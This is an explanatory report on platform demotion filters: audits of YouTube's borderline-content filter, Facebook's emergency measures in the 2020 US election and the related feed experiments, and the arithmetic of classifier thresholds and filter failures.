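The best outside check on the first year is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers' software opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. It used American internet addresses and did not log in, so the suggestions did not depend on any viewing history. The researchers kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations.

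They then trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos from the transcript, the title and description, and the comments. The comments were the most informative, and "they" was among the words that best distinguished comments under conspiracy videos. In a test on 340 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, 78% of those the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiracy videos.

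The share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. Faddoul and colleagues considered this mostly consistent with YouTube's reported reductions, though YouTube measured watch time rather than the number of recommendations.

The result was less favourable when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see. By this measure, conspiracy recommendations rose steadily after a low point in May 2019, and by the end of the study they were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced the filter.

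The 70% figure may overstate the filter's effect, because YouTube measured from January 2019, soon after conspiracy recommendations peaked in late 2018. Part of the fall might have happened without a filter, as a temporary surge of interest faded.

The filter seems to have worked channel by channel. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Over the same period, the combined share of five others rose from under 0.5% to 25%: Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones, and the researchers suspected that YouTube had exempted them as trusted sources.

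Some of that increase may be due to classifier errors. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020), Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues examined 28 videos from mainstream news channels that the same classifier had labelled conspiratorial. Most were about UFOs, and some looked like false positives, such as one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". Faddoul and colleagues had corrected their totals for the classifier's average error rate, but this would not remove errors concentrated in a few growing channels.

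The filter also suppressed some subjects more than others. The researchers found few recommendations of videos on the flat earth, miracle cures or 11 September, the three examples in YouTube's announcement, and none of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus. Yet YouTube continued to recommend videos about QAnon and a "New World Order", although the FBI had warned in 2019 that such theories were very likely to motivate some extremists to commit crimes. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube had the technical means to detect conspiracy videos, and that its choice of which to demote was mainly a matter of policy. The filter's success with the coronavirus supports this conclusion, although a new subject with a distinctive vocabulary is easier to detect than a group of loosely related political theories.

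They offered three possible reasons for the rebound. Video makers may have learned how to avoid the filter, YouTube may have been replacing manual decisions with automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria after engagement fell or users complained. They could not tell from their data which of these explained the rebound. They also could not show what YouTube recommended to people who already watched conspiracy videos, because the software had no viewing history.

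### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

A demoted video can still spread through links on other sites. Buntain and colleagues tested whether people shared such videos less on Twitter and Reddit. They collected 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from October 2018 to May 2019, roughly four months on either side of the announcement. Because YouTube does not reveal which videos it demotes, they had to use groups of videos that it had probably demoted, which they compared with mainstream news.

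The table gives the change in each group's average share of all links to YouTube after the announcement.

| Group | Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos identified by Faddoul and colleagues | 6,752 | −21% | −41% |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy channels | 85,818 | +29% | +5% |
| Videos from 69 "alternative" political channels, many far-right | 40,764 | −5% | −19% |
| Mainstream news videos | 790,377 | +46% | +19% |

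Such averages can mislead if sharing was already rising or falling, so the researchers also fitted an interrupted time series, a model that looks for a break in a trend at a known date:

ln(group links today + 1) = β₁ ln(all YouTube links today + 1) + β₂ ln(group links yesterday + 1) + β₃ (0 before the announcement, 1 after) + β₄ (days since the announcement)

The coefficient β₃ measures a sudden jump at the announcement, and β₄ measures a gradual change afterwards. Links to the conspiracy videos declined by about 0.7% a day on both sites, which adds up to a fall of more than half over four months. Links to the alternative political channels declined by about 0.3% a day. Links to the conspiracy channels showed no significant trend on either site, but on Reddit they jumped by about 16% at the announcement.

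Buntain and colleagues suggested two explanations for this jump. The channels may have deleted their most extreme videos and made milder ones, or YouTube may have replaced demoted videos with less extreme ones from the same channels. In the second case, the filter would have promoted the channels it was meant to restrain. Only YouTube's records of what replaced the demoted videos could settle this.

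The declines are weaker evidence of the filter's effect than the coefficients suggest. YouTube had recommended conspiracy videos most heavily in late 2018, and people usually share a video less as it gets older, so links to many of these videos might have declined without a filter. Links to videos from the conspiracy channels, which kept uploading new ones, had no such decline. Links to the alternative political channels' videos did decline, but not clearly until mid-May 2019. These channels' share of recommendations had dropped from 7.8% to 0.4% three months earlier, in mid-February, according to a report by Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology that Buntain and colleagues cite.

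The researchers acknowledged that a change in public interest could also explain their results. They counted links, not views, and had no data from Facebook. The filter may have reduced sharing elsewhere, but their findings do not establish that it did.

### Homepages after a run of conspiracy videos

By March 2021 the filter covered every market. Two months later, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx tested recommendations to accounts with a viewing history, which Faddoul and colleagues could not do (*Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, 2023). They created 20 Google accounts and used software to watch 15 videos on each. After every video, the software recorded the top 20 recommendations on the account's homepage, and a classifier labelled each recommendation as conspiracy content or not.

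Five accounts watched random non-conspiracy videos as a baseline, and five watched random conspiracy videos. The remaining ten began with five conspiracy videos and then followed YouTube's suggestions, each time picking the video most likely to be a conspiracy video. Half of these accounts used the suggestions beside the current video, and half used those on the homepage.

| What the accounts watched | Conspiracy recommendations relative to baseline | Videos before a significant difference | Highest share of the homepage |
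|---|---|---|---|
| Random conspiracy videos | 3.8 times | 6 | 42% |
| Suggestions beside the video | 4.8 times | 4 | 46% |
| Suggestions on the homepage | 6.3 times | 4 | 60% |

The accounts that relied on the homepage received significantly more conspiracy recommendations than those that watched random conspiracy videos. The other differences between the three conspiracy strategies could be due to chance, because each group had only five accounts.

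The multiples in the table depend on a low baseline, a little under 7% of recommendations, as the researchers' figures imply. Their classifiers scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on a measure that combines precision and recall, so they could easily have mislabelled that many ordinary videos. If most of the baseline was error, the true multiples were higher. The homepage shares are more reliable. After a handful of conspiracy videos, about half of a new account's recommendations could be of the same kind.

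This does not prove that the filter had failed. The researchers trained their classifier by labelling every video by its channel, so it could flag harmless videos from conspiracy channels, which YouTube might have had no reason to demote. Like Facebook's "Carol Smith", the accounts also had no other interests for the system to draw on, and they cannot show how many real viewers would have the same experience. Still, these new accounts presumably had no subscriptions, so their homepages consisted of recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to, which the filter covers. The average viewer's exposure could have fallen sharply even if exposure was very high for the few people who seek such videos out.

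In a second experiment, the 15 accounts that had watched conspiracy videos each watched 15 unrelated ones. The share of conspiracy recommendations declined slowly and usually remained significantly above the baseline. Schellingerhout and colleagues concluded that the pattern was harder to reverse than to create. Some persistence would be expected, though, because half of each account's history at the end was still the first 15 videos. The experiment did not test whether the share would have fallen faster if that history had been deleted, which YouTube allows.

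### Secret labels and unverifiable figures

Critics, including Gizmodo within days of the announcement, asked what "borderline" meant and who decided. YouTube says its evaluators follow public guidelines, and it later listed the factors they consider. Buntain and colleagues found it unclear how those guidelines, which Google wrote for evaluating search results, apply to videos. A factor such as "insensitive" also leaves room for disagreement, and YouTube has not published the score at which it demotes a video.

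The secrecy matters most to creators whose videos YouTube demotes. Buntain and colleagues pointed out that they receive no notice and so cannot challenge a false positive. They may notice fewer views, but a dull video would also get fewer views. The public also has to trust that YouTube does not demote lawful speech that threatens its business, such as a video calling for tighter regulation of platforms. Buntain and colleagues reported no case of this, but outsiders would struggle to detect one. X's trial tool for downloading labels shows that a platform can disclose at least some of this information.

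YouTube defends demotion as a compromise between free speech and responsibility. It argues that removing all misinformation would be wrong because misinformation changes quickly and often lacks the clear consensus that exists about terrorism or child safety. Removal can also backfire. After YouTube took down the coronavirus misinformation film *Plandemic* in May 2020, people kept posting new copies and shared links to it on BitChute, a video site with few rules. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demotion might have avoided this. Their argument is a reason to keep such videos online, but not to hide the demotion from the people who made them.

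The company's statistics raise a similar problem, because outsiders could not check them. In 2019 Mozilla complained that YouTube had given researchers no data to verify the 50% reduction it was then reporting. At a meeting that September, Mozilla asked for records of how often YouTube recommends each video and how many views result, tools to simulate a user's path, and an archive of past videos. YouTube wrote in December that it was "exploring options to bring in external researchers". When Mozilla published its volunteers' reports in 2021, still without those records, a YouTube spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that consumption of borderline content from recommendations was "significantly below 1%".

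YouTube also denies that it profits from borderline videos. Many advertisers avoid them, and the company says it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging on average, whereas Zuckerberg wrote that such content is more engaging on Facebook. In support, YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the earth is round. The first result concerns a different kind of content. The second is a poor test of appeal because YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, which reduces their views.

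### Looser removal rules since 2023

A short explainer that YouTube was distributing in November 2025 still describes the same three steps, from evaluators' ratings to models to limits on recommendations, and the same target of 0.5%. Its most recent measurement is the 70% fall in 2019. It leaves out the word "borderline" when reporting that result, so the fall appears to apply to all recommended viewing from channels that users don't subscribe to.

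The rules on what YouTube removes have changed more. In 2023 the company stopped removing most false claims about the legitimacy of the 2020 American election, according to Techdirt's *Possible Reasons Why YouTube Has Given Up Trying To Police 2020 Election*. In December 2024 it quietly gave moderators new instructions for videos in the public interest, a category that includes discussion of elections, race, gender and immigration. Such a video can now stay online if up to half of it breaks the rules, up from a quarter, according to training material seen by The New York Times and reported in The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

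The training material included real decisions. YouTube had kept a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes, because it covered current news and did not explicitly advise against vaccination. It had also kept a 43-minute discussion of government appointments that contained a slur against a transgender person. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that YouTube regularly updates its guidance and still aimed to protect free expression while "mitigating egregious harm". YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. Enforcement therefore continued, but the removal count does not measure how many videos the new exception spared.

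In December 2025 YouTube wrote public-interest exceptions into its published policies on hate speech and misinformation, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025). Some rules became stricter in the same period. YouTube's log of policy updates records a ban from October 2025 on false claims that tobacco and nicotine are not addictive or harmful. The log's 2025 entries on the community guidelines list no change to the demotion of borderline videos.

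Looser removal rules nevertheless increase the number of videos the filter has to screen, because videos that moderators once deleted now remain available for recommendation. These videos break the rules but stay up under an exception, whereas borderline content stops short of breaking them. YouTube does not explain in its public descriptions of the filter whether it demotes such videos. If it does not, the system can recommend them to strangers like any other video. If it does, the borderline category now includes material that YouTube used to remove, and a share below 0.5% in 2026 would not measure the same thing as it did in 2021.

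## Facebook's emergency demotions in the 2020 US election

Facebook switched on dozens of demotions, which staff called "break the glass" measures, around the US election of 3 November 2020. It withdrew many of them in December and restored some after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. YouTube, by contrast, kept the filter it introduced in 2019. Because Facebook turned its demotions on and off within weeks, they offer some evidence of how quickly demotion works. They also overlapped with a major experiment on Facebook's feed, which makes the experiment's results harder to interpret.

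### What the measures changed

The most detailed public record is a draft report by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack, available from Just Security (2023). It counts 63 measures and gives dates for some of them. Several concerned group recommendations, comments or page suggestions, not the news feed. These are the main ones that affected the feed:

| Measure | Started | Withdrawn | Restored in January |
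|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 Oct | 10 Dec | No date given |
| Demote political videos from low-quality news pages | 12 Oct | Kept | – |
| Demote posts in proportion to their predicted risk of hate or incitement | 20 Oct | 3 Dec | After 6 Jan, until 25 Jan |
| Stop boosting posts from groups unfit to recommend | 20 Oct | 7 Dec | After 6 Jan, until 5 Apr |
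| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 Nov | 30 Nov | 6 to 30 Jan, for new false claims |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 Nov | 3 Dec | 14 to 29 Jan |
| Favour high-quality news publishers over low-quality ones | 7 Nov | 10 Dec | 13 Jan to 16 Feb |

Proportional demotion reduced a post's distribution by the percentage chance that it broke the rules, so a post with a 40% chance lost 40% of its distribution. This resembles the remedy for borderline content that Zuckerberg had proposed in 2018. On 5 November, Facebook launched a separate rule that halved the distribution of any post that a classifier scored as at least 50% likely to be hate speech. On 9 December, it raised the cutoff to 70% and made the rule permanent.

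Other measures depended on the source of a post. Facebook gave news publishers a quality score, and publishers with low scores supplied as much as 70% of the material from pages that cast doubt on the election. Demoting these publishers was quicker than judging every claim, but it reduced the reach of their accurate articles.

Facebook did not keep all of its emergency measures in place. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, explained that they were for periods when a surge in activity might overwhelm normal enforcement. Facebook also automatically removed posts at lower confidence levels than usual, before staff had reviewed them. It accepted more mistakes in return for speed, which is easier to justify for a few weeks than permanently.

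Outsiders still have only a partial list of the emergency measures. González-Bailón, Lazer and academic colleagues (2024, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*) asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, for more details. Meta refused, saying that publishing them could make the measures less effective in future.

### The chronological-feed experiment

Academics worked with Meta on a large research project about the election. In one of its experiments, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) describes the experiment.

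Participants responded to an invitation at the top of their feeds. On Facebook, 75,189 people agreed to take part in the project's feed experiments and completed the opening surveys, according to the supplement to González-Bailón and colleagues' paper. The researchers randomly assigned 20,087 of them to a control group that kept the normal algorithm. Others received one of several altered feeds, such as the chronological one.

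Participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The chronological feed therefore reduced participants' daily time on the platforms by about a fifth.

It also changed what they saw. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The project counted a page, group or website as untrustworthy if fact-checkers had rated at least two of its posts or links false. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and content from the opposing side from 20.7% to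 18.7%.

Despite these differences, the two groups' attitudes did not diverge significantly over the three months. Guess and colleagues measured how far apart people were on policy, how much they disliked the other side, and how much they knew about politics, among other outcomes. They also found no difference in turnout.

The researchers acknowledged that three months may be too short to change political attitudes. Participants with chronological feeds also still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic, so the experiment could not remove the algorithm's indirect influence.

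### How far the emergency measures altered the comparison

Most of the demotions in the table began after the experiment started and ended before it finished, so the control group did not have Facebook's ordinary algorithm throughout. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported this, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

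To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on how often Facebook users viewed links. The links they included came from more than a thousand news sources, and each had been shared at least 100 times. They classed a source as untrustworthy if the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting as mixed, low or very low. For each week in the year around the experiment, they calculated the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources.

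The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was around 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year. A reduction of that size would bring a 10% share down to about 7.6%. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, produced similar results.

University College Dublin's press release *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) described the finding as a cut of "at least 24%" in views of misinformation. The letter itself reports a cut of "around 24%" in the share of news views that went to certain outlets, including views of their accurate articles. The true effect could be larger, because false claims about the election may have surged at the same time and hidden part of the fall.

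The true effect could also be smaller than the estimate, which compares Facebook with itself at other times. A change in what people wanted to read after the election could explain some of the difference. The study period also matches the measures poorly, because Facebook introduced several demotions in October, before the period began, and withdrew many by mid-December, well before it ended.

According to the abstract of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, as published in Science, the measures reduced misinformation in the experiment's control group. This is likely, since the control group used the same algorithm as everyone else. However, Bagchi and colleagues analysed Facebook as a whole and did not observe the participants.

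A rough calculation suggests how much the objection matters. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, the algorithmic feed contained 59 posts from untrustworthy sources for every 100 in a chronological feed of equal length. If the emergency measures had cut that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). But Bagchi and colleagues' period covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and if the cut applied only on those days, the number would be about 68. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, by 22% or 32% instead of 41%. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so these numbers are only a guide.

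Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". This caveat covers the feed they compared with Facebook's algorithm, not changes to the algorithm itself during the experiment. Members of the team have since acknowledged that the emergency measures greatly influenced what spread. David Lazer, a co-author, told Northeastern Global News that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects", though nobody could tell which of them mattered.

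*Science* published an editorial with the letter because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the original conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Bagchi and colleagues also warned more generally that a company could improve its behaviour while it knows it is being studied, because researchers register their plans in advance but platforms do not have to announce changes to their algorithms. They presented no evidence that Facebook had done this, and the election was reason enough for the measures.

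### Why a null result does not describe the recommender alone

Suppose a chronological feed shows 10 extremist posts in every 1,000, and a recommendation model would show 20. The platform adds a filter that removes half of the extremist posts the model selects, leaving 10. An experiment that compares the two feeds while the filter is running would find no difference, because each shows 10 extremist posts.

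That result accurately describes what users saw, but the model itself doubles exposure to extremist posts, and the filter cancels the increase. If the platform removes the filter, exposure will double, which no one could have predicted from the experiment. The experiment also cannot detect any effect of these posts on opinions, because both groups saw the same number of them.

In the Facebook experiment, the chronological group saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the group with the algorithmic feed, and its attitudes still did not change measurably. The emergency measures cannot explain that finding. But no group received the algorithm's choices unfiltered, so the experiment could not establish how those choices would have affected people's attitudes.

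Facebook's ordinary algorithm already included filters that demoted pages with two false ratings from fact-checkers within 90 days, and groups with three. These demotions lower a ranking score, which a chronological feed does not use. This may be one reason why the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. Audits can also measure an algorithm only in combination with its filters, because a test account records only what the filters let through. The later experiment on X has the same limitation, because it measured the effect of switching the algorithm on.

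An existing filter also makes it harder to measure the benefit of a new one. In the example, a new filter that removes 70% of extremist posts would cut exposure by 14 posts per 1,000 on its own, but by only 7 if the old filter had already removed half of those posts.

This problem also affects another experiment from the same project, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* by Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (July 2026). The experiment reduced participants' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months around the election, with no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. In a UTS commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney objects that the experiment tested extra filtering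 on "an already scrubbed platform". The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The finding is good evidence that removing a few more posts for a few months changes little, but it does not show what would happen if Facebook dropped all its filters.

### What happened when Facebook lifted the measures

González-Bailón and colleagues traced how posts spread among American adults on Facebook from July 2020 to the start of February 2021. Their main data cover 12.1 million posts that users shared at least 100 times, including about 114,000 that fact-checkers had rated false.

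Views of these false posts fell from about 50 million a day in early July to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after the election, fell back to very low levels in the second half of November, and rose again in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. The number of new false posts that spread widely increased about tenfold in early to mid-December.

The timing suggests that demotions can work within days or weeks and their effect fades about as quickly. Twitter similarly estimated that demoting labelled tweets and hashtags reduced views of them by 40% in election week and about 80% by 14 December, according to Just Security.

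The emergency measures cannot account for the whole decline on Facebook, because it began three months before them. González-Bailón and colleagues think that Facebook was tightening moderation throughout the summer and autumn, and that the emergency measures accelerated the decline. The researchers had expected false posts to become more common as the election approached, but they had no independent measure of how many people were posting or looking for them.

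The pattern also depends on how researchers define misinformation. When the team counted all posts from untrustworthy sources instead of individual posts rated false, the decline before the election was less dramatic, and there was no fall after 6 January. This broader count includes accurate posts and misses most false posts by ordinary users.

The jump on 4 November shows that demotions already in force may not stop a new wave of claims. Facebook began demoting posts with keywords linked to voter-fraud claims on 5 November, after the jump had begun. Its existing penalties for repeated misinformation applied to pages and groups but not to individual users, who started 89% of the widely shared false posts. The measure against individual users also began on 5 November and lasted four weeks.

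Facebook began withdrawing measures when its indicators of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. But the demotions were still active when these indicators were measured, so Facebook could not tell from them whether the danger had passed or the demotions were suppressing it. Withdrawing one measure for a random sample of users would have helped to show which was true.

The company had set 8 December as its target date for withdrawing the measures, and later removed at least 34 of the 63. It rejected a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the measures until Georgia's runoff election on 5 January, because it reserved them for national events. Staff mistakenly switched off three measures for groups too early, including the freeze on hateful or violent comment threads. They decided not to restore them because the error was unlikely to be obvious.

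In another, longer failure, a system that deleted or restricted high-profile posts stopped working in early November, and a data scientist raised the alarm only on 17 December. By the time engineers recognised the fault in mid-January, 3,100 highly viral posts had escaped deletion or a warning label, according to Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, quoted in the supplement to González-Bailón and colleagues' paper.

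Critics have linked the withdrawal to the attack on the Capitol. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one part of its election plan. He noted that many measures had stayed in place and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them. González-Bailón and colleagues' data show that false posts reached more people after Facebook began withdrawing the measures. They do not show whether those posts changed anyone's beliefs or persuaded anyone to go to Washington.

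## What repeated manual tuning costs

Facebook introduced, adjusted and withdrew its emergency demotions within a few months. Platforms do the same kind of work all year, usually more slowly. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) examined cases where companies had changed large recommendation systems to serve aims such as accuracy or well-being, and found a common three-step cycle.

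Designers first identify a problem, such as people clicking on videos that don't match their titles, and define a concept for it, such as clickbait. They then make the concept detectable by software, usually by having people label examples and training a classifier on the labels. Finally, they adjust the system. During training, they can add the concept to the model's objectives. When deciding which new versions to launch, they can track how common the unwanted material is and favour versions that reduce it. When the system serves recommendations, they can remove or reorder items the model has already scored, as a downstream filter does.

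Stray and colleagues write that this practice has worked for various issues, but they criticise it as reactive. Designers deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and each cycle of research, labelling and training takes "months if not years". A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, rewarding time spent in an app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but could encourage addiction. Designers are also most likely to notice problems that affect them and their social circles, and they judge them by their own moral views.

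Facebook's group recommendations fit the complaint about delay. Monica Lee presented the 64% finding in 2016, and the company stopped recommending political groups about four years later. Decisions on single items can be slow too. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak) cites a finding that more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest come over 30 days after posting. Some of these decisions concern old posts that few people still see, so the figure does not measure how many views content gets before a decision.

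### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a platform makes 10,000,000 recommendations, of which 50,000 are borderline. Its filter blocks 80% of the borderline recommendations (its recall) and 1% of the acceptable ones (its false positive rate). It therefore blocks 40,000 borderline recommendations and 99,500 acceptable ones. Only 29% of what it blocks is borderline, because acceptable recommendations outnumber borderline ones by 199 to 1.

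The platform then introduces a new ranking model that selects twice as many borderline items. The unchanged filter now lets through 20,000 of them instead of 10,000. To return to 10,000, engineers have to raise recall to 90% by lowering the score at which the filter blocks an item. This also blocks more items that aren't borderline, and how many more depends on how well the classifier separates the two kinds. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, the false positive rate rises to about 3%.

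| | Old model | New model, same threshold | New model, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline items recommended before filtering | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Borderline items let through | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable items blocked | 99,500 | 99,000 | 297,000 |
| Borderline share of blocked items | 29% | 45% | 23% |

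The stricter filter stops 10,000 more borderline items but also blocks 198,000 more acceptable ones, about 20 for each extra borderline item stopped. Software can compute the best threshold only after someone decides how many acceptable items are worth losing to stop one borderline item.

The last row of the table, which engineers call precision, can mislead a team that tracks only that figure. Precision rises from 29% to 45% with the new model, even though twice as much borderline material reaches users.

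Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The invented filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.04% to match that without losing recall. Real removal systems can reach this level partly because they act on clearer violations than borderline content. A company can always raise precision by acting only on the most obvious cases, so the figure does not show how much Meta misses.

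### What forces engineers to retune

New events bring new vocabulary, as the voter-fraud claims of November 2020 did. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists regional code words, changing slang and emoji meanings among the things the company's systems must track.

Expanding into new countries multiplies the work, because a classifier trained on English may be useless in another language. YouTube took two years to extend its borderline filter from the United States to every market. Meta's older systems covered around 80 languages. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow appeals, especially in smaller or struggling markets.

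Ranking models also change. In May 2026, X released new components for finding candidate posts, months after publishing its rebuilt system. A change like this can alter how many hateful posts reach the visibility filter, as in the invented example, but X does not publish that number.

People who profit from unwanted content adapt as well. CBS News interviewed more than a dozen people who ran Instagram accounts devoted to graphic violence and sold promotions on them to gambling sites and other advertisers that Meta's advertising rules exclude. They usually deleted the promotions after 24 hours to avoid detection. Some sold whole accounts. The buyer would delete every post and change the name and picture but keep the followers, so a classifier run on the account's current posts would not detect the violence that had attracted its audience.

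Finally, companies change their own rules. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appeared with signs of a threat, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A classifier that recognises only QAnon material cannot apply this rule, so engineers have to combine it with one that recognises threats.

### Demotions that failed without warning

A filter can have the right threshold and still fail because of a software fault. In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the news feed, according to an internal report obtained by The Verge (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022). Facebook was supposed to demote accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. Instead it was giving their posts wider distribution, and their views rose by up to 30%. The engineers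 could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

The fault had been in the system since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. While it was active, Facebook also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report estimated that the fault had exposed up to half of all news feed views to potential "integrity risks". This figure probably describes how much of the feed the fault could have affected. It does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

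Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, confirmed five separate episodes but called the increases small and temporary. He also said only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for demotion or promotion. Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that Osborne gave no data to support this. The Verge reported that Facebook could still delete posts that clearly broke its rules.

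Instagram had a shorter but more visible failure on 26 February 2025, when users around the world found their Reels, the app's short videos, full of killings, injuries and fights. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that caused Instagram to recommend videos it should not have, but did not explain the error, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. Many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, so Instagram had already identified them as graphic. At least part of the failure must have been in the step that should have kept labelled videos out of recommendations.

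Matthew Furman, a student who ran more than 40 accounts of this kind, told CBS News that videos he had posted months earlier went viral that day. He estimated that he gained 200,000 followers and guessed that Instagram had changed its algorithm. His description is consistent with a ranking model that had always predicted high engagement for these videos and a filter that temporarily stopped holding them back, but only Meta could confirm this.

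The ordinary filter also let some of this content through. CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram suggested to users even though it had flagged posts from those accounts. In some cases Instagram had put a warning on one clip but not on a nearly identical one from the same account.

### Meta's retreat from demotion in 2025

Meta has also deliberately abandoned demotions. In January 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who had resisted several of Facebook's integrity proposals in 2017 and 2018, said the company demoted too much content merely because its systems predicted a violation. Meta would drop most of these demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. It would also end its fact-checking programme in the United States and wait for users to report less serious violations before acting on them. It had limited political posts since 2021 but would again recommend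 them to people whose behaviour suggested an interest.

psychoftech, in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, argued that the changes to the algorithm were the least clear part of the announcement and probably the most consequential. Fact-checking had always been small. By one estimate, fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the United States in January 2020.

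Meta has mainly reported on its mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States more than 75% lower than before the effort began. Better systems may explain some of the drop, but a company that acts less often also makes fewer mistakes. If engineers cut the invented filter's false positives by 75% by moving its threshold alone, recall would fall from 80% to about 64%. With the old ranking model, 18,000 borderline items would get through instead of 10,000.

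Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed most:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce enforcement mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
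| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The threefold rise cannot all be due to the policy change, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a new way of labelling the samples used to calculate prevalence. The first increase is more informative because it came before the new labelling, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes it partly to the effort to make fewer mistakes. Views of violent content rose by 30% to 50% in that quarter, from a very low level.

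None of these numbers covers borderline posts that stay within the rules, so they cannot show what happened when Meta stopped demoting such posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has tried to measure the wider effects. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the group found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group's report focused on abuse of American politicians and also found a surge in comments inciting violence against Donald Trump.

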